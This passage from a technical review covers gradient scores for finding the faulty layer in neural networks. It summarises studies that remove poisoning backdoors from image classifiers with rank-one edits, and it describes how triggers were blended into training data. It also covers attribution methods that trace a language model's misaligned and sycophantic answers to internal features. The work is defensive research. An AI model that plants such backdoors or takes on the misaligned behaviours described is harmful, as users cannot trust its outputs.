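Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove this result neuron by neuron in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, where they call gradient times weight "synaptic saliency". Because each layer has the same total, a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its size. With a total of 36, a layer of 36 weights averages 1 and a layer of 3,600 averages 0.01. Tanaka and colleagues used this to explain why some methods that shrink networks by deleting the lowest-scoring weights can remove the entire largest layer. Someone looking for faults by average score would instead keep choosing small layers.

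Biases break the equality, but this doesn't help locate the faulty layer. In Tanaka and colleagues' version of the law for networks with biases, the totals for two neighbouring layers' weights differ only by gradient times bias in the earlier layer. Skip connections make more of a difference because they allow different residual blocks to have different totals. Within a block, applying Euler's theorem to the convolutions' output F alone shows that both convolutions have the same total, Σ F × ∂L/∂F. The negative of this total is also the linear estimate of how much deleting the block's two convolutions would change the loss. So the score is useful for comparing residual blocks, but not the layers inside them. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path between two inputs, have a similar constraint on their totals at each layer.

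The conservation law also explains why trained networks tend to be balanced. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the square of a weight changes at a rate of −2 times gradient times weight. Summed over a layer, that rate is the same for every layer. Du and colleagues prove that the difference between two layers' squared norms therefore stays constant during training, so layers that start with small weights end with similar norms. In the two-weight example, a balanced network with the same output has w = v = √6, and both gradients are about 14.7, so the difference between 18 and 12 came entirely from the imbalance. Larger steps and penalties on large weights make the result approximate in practice.

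To get a score that ignores rescaling but can still differ between layers, Kim multiplies the norm of the weights by the norm of the gradient. In ReLU networks without biases or skip connections, the conservation law gives this product a simple meaning, which follows from the definition of the angle between two vectors:

‖Wₗ‖ × ‖∂L/∂Wₗ‖ = |C| / |cos φₗ|

Here C is the total that all the layers share, and φₗ is the angle between layer l's weights and its gradient. When C isn't 0, the layer with the highest score is the one whose gradient is closest to perpendicular to its weights. A change along the weights only scales the layer's output, which any other layer could do as well, while a perpendicular change alters what the layer computes. The score is therefore higher for layers whose gradient points towards a change that the other layers may be unable to make, which is closer to what an engineer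 wants.

The product of the norms tends to grow with the number of weights, though, and it stays the same only when whole layers change scale. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a finer rescaling, which multiplies one neuron's incoming weights and divides its outgoing ones by the same factor, and this can change the product of the norms. Multiplying each weight by its derivative and summing the absolute values avoids this second problem, because the rescaling leaves each weight's product unchanged.

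Kim's product selected the same heads in both versions of the network in all 66 tests. Evening out the weights before computing gradients did too, as did switching off each head and measuring the effect. But Kim points out that a consistent choice can still be a bad one, because removing the same heads from both versions after evening out the weights could still reduce accuracy.

### Networks with batch normalisation

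Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a convolution's output over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the convolution's weights doubles the output, its mean and its standard deviation, so the result stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero). The loss therefore satisfies L(2W) = L(W), and differentiating both sides gives

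∇L(2W) = ½ ∇L(W)

When a layer is followed by batch normalisation, doubling its weights halves their gradient, and no other layer has to change to keep the network's output the same. RGN falls to a quarter, because the gradient norm halves while the weight norm doubles. Since batch normalisation treats each channel separately, the same holds for a single filter.

When batch normalization follows a layer, gradient times weight sums to 0 over that layer's weights. Multiplying the weights by a factor c doesn't change the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is 0, and that derivative is the sum of gradient times weight. Tanaka and colleagues point out that this applies in training mode, when the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored values that don't change with the weights, so normalization acts as a fixed scale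 and shift, and the sum is generally not 0. Evaluation mode is usually the better choice for computing gradients, because the network was in that mode when it made the errors. Gradients still depend on scale in this mode, since doubling a filter along with its stored mean and standard deviation preserves the function but halves the gradient.

Transformers use related forms of normalisation, but their invariance is only approximate. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, residual connections and the last layer, which has no normalisation after it, among the things that break the invariance.

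### Small steps and large corrections

Even after adjusting for scale, a gradient predicts only the effect of a very small change to a layer, and a correction has to be large enough to change the answer. Suppose that changing layer A by an amount d changes the loss by −10d + 100d², while changing layer B by d changes it by −2d + d². Layer A's gradient is five times as large, but changing A can reduce the loss by at most 0.25, at d = 0.05. Changing B can reduce it by 1, at d = 1. Layer B is the better one to correct because of the quadratic terms, which the gradient doesn't measure.

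A layer can be at fault even when its gradient is exactly 0. If w = −0.1 and v = 3 in the network above, the ReLU outputs 0 for x = 1, and raising w slightly doesn't change that. If the correct answer is 6, raising w to 2 fixes the error. Real layers have many neurons, so their gradients are rarely all 0, but the gradient still omits what the inactive neurons could contribute.

Experiments that compare attributions with the effects of real changes have had mixed results. *LAYA* (2025) tested layer attributions by leaving out one layer at a time and measuring the change in a classifier's confidence. For two gradient-based methods, the rank correlation between the attributions and these changes averaged about 0.89 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but about 0.43 on another dataset. The test measures each layer's influence on a prediction, but the most influential layer need not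 be the best one to correct.

The agreement was weaker in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which concerns features inside a language model. Attribution scores correlated only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of pushing a feature up or down, and they did not significantly predict the effect's direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures: gradients measure local sensitivity, while the changes people want to predict are larger.

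### Randomisation tests

Researchers have studied the reliability of attributions most closely for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checks whether the map changes. The other compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same under these changes cannot help debug the model. Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector that uses no trained network.

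Later work showed that these tests are easy to misread. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that random noise gets excellent scores, because a noisy map doesn't resemble the one before it. Randomising the last layers leaves much of the earlier processing in place, so a good map should keep some of its structure. They also found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

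More recent papers use the tests more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats them as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises weights layer by layer, but leaves out one common similarity measure because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. Tests that alter the input have weaknesses too. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a method optimised for such a test can get a leading score by making the network rely on internal features that it didn't use for the original image.

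An engineer could adapt the randomisation test to layers by ranking them in the trained network and again in an untrained copy. If the rankings match, they probably reflect the architecture, as the results of Quélennec and colleagues suggest they might. But different rankings wouldn't show that the score is meaningful. Kim's test checks whether a ranking stays the same when the weights change but the network's function doesn't. Gradient norms can pass the randomisation test and fail Kim's, because they depend on both what the network has learned and the arbitrary scale of its weights.

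### Which normalisation removes which problem

Comparing a layer's gradients on errors with its gradients on correct examples removes more of these problems than any adjustment based on the weights. Suppose a layer's gradient norm averages 18 on errors and 2 on correct examples. Tripling its weights and dividing another layer's by 3 changes the averages to 6 and ⅔, but their ratio is still 9. Layer size cancels in the same way, as does the scale of a filter's own weights in Levin and colleagues' standardised saliency.

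The shared error doesn't cancel completely from a ratio of averages, because inputs with the largest errors count most in each average. If we take the logarithm of each norm before averaging, the shared error adds the same number to every layer's score on a given input, so it cannot affect their order. With several classes, this removes the effect of the error vector's length but not its direction. The logarithmic version follows from the formulas above but has no experimental support.

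| Score for a layer | Does rescaling whole layers change it? | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Yes | Tends to grow with layer size |
| Gradient norm ÷ number of weights | Yes | Can favour small layers |
| Relative gradient norm | Yes, more strongly | Depends on the size of the error |
| Sum of gradient × weight | No | Equal for all layers in a plain ReLU network; 0 before batch normalisation in training mode |
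| Weight norm × gradient norm | No | Tends to grow with layer size; changes if single neurons are rescaled |
| Average norm on errors ÷ average norm on correct examples | No | Gives more weight to the worst mistakes |
| Average log norm on errors − average log norm on correct examples | No | Untested; still depends on which classes are confused |

Normalising a layer's gradient, by any method, does not make it predict the effect of a large change to that layer. To measure that effect, an engineer has to change the layer and count the errors.

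## Comparing a failing input with a corrected copy

Sometimes an engineer has both an input that the network gets wrong and a corrected copy that it gets right. In a backdoor attack, for example, someone adds images with a small pattern, called a trigger, to the training data and labels them all as one class. The trained network then assigns that class to almost any image with the trigger. An engineer who can remove the trigger from an image can trace how the difference between the two copies passes through the network's activations.

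### Integrated gradients at an inner layer

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among the features of its input. The method moves in small steps along a straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to the input of interest. At each step, it multiplies the change in each feature by the output's gradient with respect to that feature. It then adds up each feature's products across all the steps. The features' totals sum to the whole change in the output, a property called completeness.

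With a corrected copy available, the failing input can serve as the reference. Let x̃ be the failing input, x the clean copy, and f the output of interest, such as the score of the correct class. The path is x̃ + α(x − x̃), with α going from 0 to 1. If hⱼ is the activation of neuron j in some inner layer, the neuron's attribution is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced this quantity as "conductance". *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that it equals integrated gradients along the path followed by the layer's activations. This makes conductance simple to compute, as the sum over all steps of the neuron's gradient times the change in its activation since the previous step.

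The method follows a path because the gradient at a single point can miss an important neuron. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a network doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. At an input of 1, the doubled value is 2, which is above the cap, so the output's gradient with respect to that value is 0 even though the output depends on it entirely. Along the path from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 until the doubled value reaches the cap, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in the output.

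Completeness holds at inner layers too. By the chain rule, summing (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) over all the neurons in a layer gives df/dα, and integrating that gives

Σⱼ Aⱼ = f(x) − f(x̃)

The right-hand side is the same for every layer. Suppose a first layer has one neuron that detects the object in an image (h₁) and one that detects the trigger (h₂). A second layer computes g = h₁ − 3h₂, and the output is f = 2g. With the trigger, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so g = −1 and f = −2. Without it, h₁ is still 2 but h₂ = 0, so g = 2 and f = 4. Multiplying each neuron's change by its gradient gives 0 for h₁, −1 × −6 = 6 for h₂, and 3 × 2 = 6 for g. The trigger detector, h₂, correctly has the largest attribution in the first layer, but both layers total 6, so the totals don't show which layer to correct. The sum of gradient times weight had the same problem.

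The chain-rule argument applies only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. A convolution inside a residual block fails this condition because the skip connection carries part of the change around it. The convolution's total can differ from those of other layers, but the difference partly reflects how the block divides the signal between the convolution and the skip connection.

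It is also unclear how much integrating along the path helps in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an ImageNet classifier one at a time and measured the effects. These correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the product of gradient and activation, though they argue that removing single filters artificially favours the simpler score. In Shrikumar and colleagues' test on a digit classifier, integrating along the path predicted the effect of removing neurons no better than multiplying one gradient by the change in activation. They warn against relying on the single gradient elsewhere, because of cases like the capped network.

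### Editing a layer with a rank-one change

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues get around the equal totals by asking how much a particular kind of edit could do at each layer. The edit treats a layer as a memory that looks up values by key. A key k is the layer's input at one position in the image, and the value is the layer's output there, v = Wk. The aim is to give the failing image's key k* the value v* that the layer produces for the clean copy, without disturbing the values of ordinary keys. The new weights are

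W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary data. The added matrix is a column vector Λ times a row vector, which makes this a rank-one edit. Setting Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) gives k* exactly the value v*, and of all the changes that do so, this one alters the ordinary values least in total squared error.

Suppose a layer has the weights W = (1, 5), where the first input feature is common and the second appears almost only with the trigger. Let C have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The failing key k* = (1, 1) produces 6, but the clean copy produces 1. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.01, 1), Λ is about −4.95, and the new weights are about (0.95, 0.05). The failing key now produces 1, and an ordinary key (1, 0) produces about 0.95, close to its original output of 1. Without C⁻¹, the edit would change both weights equally, to (−1.5, 2.5), and the ordinary key would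 produce −1.5.

Researchers first used such edits on image generators. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) adapted them to language models, where the edits change what an MLP layer outputs for the subject of a fact.

Yang and colleagues' version needs the clean copy to supply v*. The network already produces the right activations when the trigger is absent, so the edit only has to redirect the trigger's key to those activations. Yang and colleagues also assume that the network saw corrupted examples in training, so C can include the keys those examples produce. They argue that editing a model for unfamiliar data has neither advantage and therefore needs more examples and disturbs more of what the model has learned.

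### Choosing the layer to edit

For the attribution at layer l, Yang and colleagues multiply each neuron's whole change in activation by its average gradient along the path:

Mⱼ = (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x̃)) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hⱼ) dα

They state that these values also sum to f(x) − f(x̃) in every layer. That is true if each activation changes at a steady rate along the path or has a constant gradient, but not in general. For example, if h = x² and f = h², the output changes by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the formula gives 1 × ∫ 2α² dα = ⅔. In practice, they estimate the average gradient from only two points on the path.

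The error matters less than it might, because the method does not rank layers by their totals. It multiplies the attribution by the direction that a rank-one edit can change, and takes the size of the result:

Gₗ = ‖Mˡ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When Mˡ and C⁻¹k* are single vectors, it equals the product of their lengths.

The length of Mˡ can differ between layers even when their attributions have the same sum. Attributions of 3 and 3 have a length of about 4.2, while attributions of 10 and −4, which also sum to 6, have a length of about 10.8. The length of C⁻¹k* is greater when the failing input produces a key unlike the layer's usual ones. So a layer scores highly when the correction depends on large activation changes there and an edit can make those changes without affecting much else.

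Yang and colleagues call the score a proxy for how quickly a small edit would close the gap between the two outputs. Like the gradient scores, it discards the sign and changes with rescaling. Without the sign, it estimates the size of an edit's effect but not whether the edit helps. As an example of rescaling, doubling the activations entering a layer and halving its weights multiplies C by 4 and k* by 2, which halves C⁻¹k* and therefore the layer's score. The paper's appendix describes a slightly different calculation, which multiplies the attribution by C^(−1/2), and the same rescaling would also halve that score.

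The score is the first step of a loop:

1. Score every layer for the failing image and its clean copy, and choose the highest.
2. Apply rank-one editing to that layer for a fixed number of epochs.
3. Measure the remaining gap between the outputs for the two copies, and the accuracy lost on a labelled dataset.
4. If the lost accuracy is within a set budget, keep the edit and return to step 1, until the gap is small enough. If it exceeds the budget, discard the last edit and stop.

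The scores must be recomputed after each edit because the edit changes the activations and gradients they depend on. For backdoors, the edits were allowed to lower accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the method can work with one clean image, but it also needs ordinary data to compute C and labelled data to measure the lost accuracy.

### How often the score finds the best layer

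Yang and colleagues first edited eight layers of ResNet-18 one at a time and found that the best one to edit varied with the dataset and the kind of fault. They then trained 12 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of skin-lesion photographs, using two trigger patterns. For each network, they edited each candidate layer in turn, ranked the results, and checked how the best layer had ranked by their score.

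| Architecture | Networks | Candidate layers | Best layer ranked first | Best layer in top three | Best layer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The score ranked the best layer first in 9 of the 12 networks, while choosing at random would be right in about one on average. This is good evidence for the score because the comparison uses real edits to every candidate. But 12 networks is a small sample, and they share a few datasets and trigger patterns. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as always choosing the layer that was best most often in the other networks.

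Here, the layer considered most responsible is the one where a rank-one edit best repairs the error. Nobody knows which layer "contains" a backdoor learned from poisoned data, since training could have spread it over many layers. A different kind of correction could also work best at a different layer.

### Correcting backdoors

For the main backdoor test, Yang and colleagues blended a Firefox logo into 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and 0.1% of ImageNet's, and relabelled those images as the first class. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. Attack success is the share of images with the logo that the network assigns to that class.

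| Method | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolution | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolution | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one edit, always the last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
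| Rank-one edit, selected layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one edit, selected layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

With one clean image, the full method nearly eliminated the backdoor on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the type of edit, since always editing the last layer reduced attack success from 99.94% to 2.57%. Choosing which layer to edit reduced it by a further 1.23 percentage points. On ImageNet, also with one image, choosing the layer lowered attack success by 1.4 points and accuracy by 1.1 points compared with editing the last layer.

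Layer selection helped more with the second trigger, a phoenix logo. On ImageNet, attack success with one clean image was 15.24% after editing the last layer and 6.15% after editing selected layers. Accuracy was slightly higher with selection. Some of this advantage may come from spreading the edits over several layers, which the fixed-layer version cannot do. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen layers in each round, which would separate the effect of spreading the edits from the effect of choosing particular layers.

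The corrections also worked when the trigger was in a different position from the one in the example used to make them. Yang and colleagues trained a network with triggers in five positions and corrected it with one image that had the trigger at the bottom right. Attack success for that position fell from 99.74% to 6.36%, and for the three other positions they report, it fell to between 8.95% and 9.47%. Images with the trigger in those other positions are a form of held-out failure, although they all contain the same pattern.

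### Correcting reliance on misleading features

A network can also classify an image correctly by relying on an irrelevant pattern. Yang and colleagues added a pattern to half of one class's training images in CIFAR-10 without changing their labels, so the network learned to associate the pattern with that class. They measured this reliance as the accuracy on images of the class with the pattern minus the accuracy on those without it. Editing the network using one clean image reduced this gap from 5.58 to 1.86 percentage points, while editing only the last layer reduced it to 2.23. On ImageNet, where 60% of the class's images had the pattern, the gap fell from 10.41 to 4.17 points, compared with a fall to 6.25 when only the last layer was edited.

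In the skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear beside some of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones. Nobody added the patches for the experiment, and an EfficientNet-B4 classifier had learned to use them. The researchers made clean copies by hand, covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the photograph. With ten such copies, the gap fell from 26.0 points to 1.5, whereas editing the last layer reduced it to 4.5 and fine-tuning reduced it to 21.0.

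The correction narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy on images with patches from 87.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy on images without patches barely changed, going from 61.5% to 61.0%. The edit removed a shortcut without improving the network's ability to classify the skin itself.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background (land or water) usually matches the kind of bird. With ten clean images, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 62.90% to 69.18%, and overall accuracy barely changed. Editing the last layer instead raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination to 66.84%. In all three tests, as with the backdoors, selecting layers worked better than always editing the last one, but the choice of editing method usually mattered more.

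Yang and colleagues compared the edit only with fine-tuning the last convolutional layer by ordinary gradient descent, which is a weak baseline. They did not compare it with fine-tuning the whole network on the same clean images, or with retraining the network from the start on cleaned data. Their results show that a targeted correction can remove a backdoor with few resources, but not whether it works as well as full retraining.

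### Comparing two outputs of a language model

Corrected copies are harder to make for language models. A failing prompt can be thousands of words long, with no trigger to remove. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, instead keep the prompt and compare two possible outputs. They find the first token at which the model departs from a correct answer, and a contrast token that would have kept it on course. The quantity they attribute is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

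Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(contrast token)

Layer-wise relevance propagation traces this difference back through the network, assigning shares of it to the activations in each layer and finally to the prompt tokens. It resembles multiplying activations by gradients, but with modified rules for the nonlinear parts of the network. Activations and prompt tokens with positive shares favour the wrong token, and those with negative shares favour the contrast token.

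In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma after "golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative attribution in this model, but in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly counted against writing a comma. Giving too little weight to relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

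Most failures never reached this stage. The table shows how many had a clear pair of tokens to compare.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Usable for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The main obstacle was finding a contrast token. Tan and colleagues required that substituting this token put the model back on a correct path, and about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 had no such token. This requirement excludes many failures that result from several small mistakes or from a task that the model cannot do.

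A closer analysis of 57 usable failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH found no visible explanation in the attributions to the prompt for 23 of them. Tracing the connections between layers explained some of these, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. If a fifth of all failures are usable and the prompt attributions explain 60% of those, the prompt attributions alone explain roughly one failure in eight.

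Deciding whether an attribution explains a failure also takes judgement. Two annotators agreed on the category in 71.4% of IFEval cases and 47.4% of EvalPlus cases before discussing their definitions. Agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88.2% afterwards. A more objective test is to hide the tokens with the highest attributions until the model stops preferring the wrong token. Over 60 failures, this required hiding 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 when the tokens were ranked by plain gradients. However, the model may still produce a different wrong token.

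In the 23 harder cases, the largest shifts in attribution at the final token mostly occurred around layers 20 to 26 of a 28-layer model, and Tan and colleagues suggest intervening in the last six to eight layers. The evidence for this is weak. The model computes its next token only from the last layer's activations at the final position, so attribution has to concentrate at that position by the last layer, whatever the error. Tan and colleagues also did not compare these cases with a matching set of correct answers or test a correction in those layers.

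### Tracing misaligned answers to features

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) also compares outputs, but uses whole answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a model repeatedly on the same prompt until they had one answer with an unwanted behaviour and one without it, then looked for the features in the model's activations that favoured the unwanted answer.

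A sparse autoencoder supplies the features. It is a separate network that learns to represent each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and many of the directions correspond to recognisable ideas. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to a. The result estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. Since both answers follow the same prompt, a is the same for both and only g differs. Subtracting one answer's attribution from the other's removes much of what they share.

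Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast this attribution with the gradient alone. The gradient finds features that could strongly affect an answer, even if they are inactive on the prompt, while the attribution also requires the feature to be active. The attribution is a linear estimate, so it is inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's actual activation and its average.

Their first case was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, for which they used 35 pairs of answers. The second was a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, for which they used 148 pairs. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

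Many of the 100 features changed the behaviour in the expected direction. They did so more often, and more strongly on average, than the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. This supports the earlier distinction between sensitivity and causal effect, because the features that differed most were not the best ones to intervene on.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was active on heated political argument, and steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These increases show that the feature can cause the behaviour, but steering changed no weights, so they do not show which layer to retrain.

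The method also cannot compare layers, because the researchers chose one middle layer in advance and used its activations. A related OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes an autoencoder with two million features trained on one middle layer of GPT-4o. Ranking layers this way would require an autoencoder for each layer and a way to compare scores between them.

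### Failures without a corrected copy

Without a corrected copy, an engineer has to choose another reference, such as a black image or an average activation. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes such a baseline as uninformative and notes that the network should give it a score near zero. The attribution then explains the whole prediction instead of the failure. In the example with the trigger detector, moving from a black image with h₁ = h₂ = 0 to the failing image changes the output from 0 to −2, with 4 attributed to the object detector and −6 to the trigger detector. The trigger detector still has the larger attribution in magnitude, but the results now also include everything else that affects the output, which could be thousands of neurons in a real network.

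Without a corrected copy, the engineer also has no target for the edit. A rank-one edit requires knowing what the layer should have produced, and a black image doesn't provide that. A contrast token or a better answer identifies the desired output, but not the correct activations for the layers in between. Activation patching is also impossible without those activations.

Another image of the same class is a poor substitute for a corrected copy. If a network mistakes a curled-up cat for a dog, a photograph of a different cat will also differ in pose, lighting and background, and the attribution will include these differences too. Even when a corrected copy is possible, someone has to notice the misleading feature and remove it, as with the patches in the skin photographs. Yang and colleagues leave automating both steps to future work. Pasichnyk ranked layers using ordinary CIFAR-10 errors,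 which had no corrected copies. For errors like those, an engineer still has to rely on gradients from the failing images.

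## Testing the method on faults in a known part of the network

Researchers can test a gradient score by damaging one known part of a working network. They then check whether the score ranks that part first and whether retraining it restores the accuracy. The original network's accuracy shows how well a complete repair should perform. Ordinary errors don't allow this direct check, because nobody knows which layer the score should rank first.

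Lee and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022, using an approach they called surgical fine-tuning. They trained a few neighbouring layers of a network and froze the rest.

### Noise in one block

The network was a ResNet-26 with three blocks of convolutions and a final classifier layer, trained on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one of these four parts. They then fine-tuned each part separately, and also the whole network, on images from the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

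| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Whichever of the three blocks had noise added, tuning that block gave the highest accuracy. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block gave 92.5% accuracy, while tuning the last layer gave 33.7%.

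When the noise was in the last layer instead, tuning the third block reached 92.0% and tuning the last layer 91.8%, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Comparing the two repairs therefore could not show which part had the fault. The last layer computes weighted sums of the third block's outputs, so the third block can learn new outputs that suit the noisy weights. Tuning the last layer compensates much less well for noise in the third block (62.0%), because the last layer can only reweight features that the noise has already scrambled.

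Lee and colleagues conclude that tuning the damaged part works better than tuning everything. The evidence is strong only for the first block, where the difference was 4.7 points. In the other three cases, skipping the diagnosis and tuning the whole network would have lost less than one point.

### Relative gradient norm and signal-to-noise ratio

Lee and colleagues then tested whether they could use gradients to choose the layers automatically. One criterion was the relative gradient norm (RGN), which is the gradient norm divided by the weight norm. They computed it for each tensor, counting a layer's weights and biases separately. They expected tensors with a large RGN to carry more information about the new task.

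The Auto-RGN method sets a separate learning rate for each tensor instead of picking a fixed set of layers to train. At each epoch, it scales the RGN values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the base learning rate by them. If the base learning rate is 0.001, a tensor with a scaled value of 1 trains at 0.001 and one with a value of 0.1 trains at 0.0001.

The other criterion, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measures whether different inputs call for the same change. Let gᵢⱼ be the derivative for weight j on input i. For each weight, the ratio is

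SNRⱼ = (mean of gᵢⱼ over inputs)² / (variance of gᵢⱼ over inputs)

and the tensor's score is the average over its weights. (The formula printed in the paper takes the mean and variance over weights, but the text describes a comparison across inputs.) Suppose two inputs give derivatives of 3 and −1 for one weight, and 1.5 and 0.5 for another. Both have a mean of 1, but the variances are 4 and 0.25, so the ratios are 0.25 and 4. Auto-SNR freezes the layers whose score falls below a threshold, which the engineer has to tune. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its derivatives by the same number, which cancels from the ratio, so SNR avoids RGN's dependence on scale.

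On the noisy networks, Auto-RGN scored between 92.0% and 92.8% wherever the noise was, about as well as tuning the best single part. It also gave higher learning rates to the layers in the damaged block than to the others. This is good evidence that RGN can respond to a fault, because a fixed preference for certain layers could not have followed the noise from one block to another. Such a preference was a real possibility, since Quélennec and colleagues found that the ranking of layers in an image network barely changed between tasks. The noise's effect on the weight norm doesn't explain the result either, since random noise tends to increase that norm and so lower the RGN.

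The faults were severe, though. With noise in the second block, tuning the first block left accuracy at 27.7%. A score that detects damage on this scale may not detect whatever causes the last few per cent of errors in a good classifier. Pasichnyk's ranking was based on errors of that kind, and it did no better than a random choice of layers.

### Shifts in real data

Most of the experiments by Lee and colleagues involved healthy networks and changed data, a situation called distribution shift. They trained each network on one dataset, then fine-tuned it on between 400 and 5,000 labelled images from a changed version. The main comparison covers three kinds of change:

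- In CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C, the images are corrupted, for example by blur, noise or frost. Tuning the first block worked best.
- In Living-17 and Entity-30, the classes stay the same but contain new subgroups, such as different vegetables in the class "vegetables". Tuning a middle block worked best.
- In CIFAR-Flip, class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a misleading association from the original data no longer holds, such as the one between hair colour and gender. Tuning the last layer worked best.

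The table shows the percentage accuracy on the changed data for several ways of choosing what to tune. For the last column, Lee and colleagues tuned each block separately and kept the version that did best on held-out changed images.

| Dataset | No tuning | Everything | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Trying every block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
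| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 | 17.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

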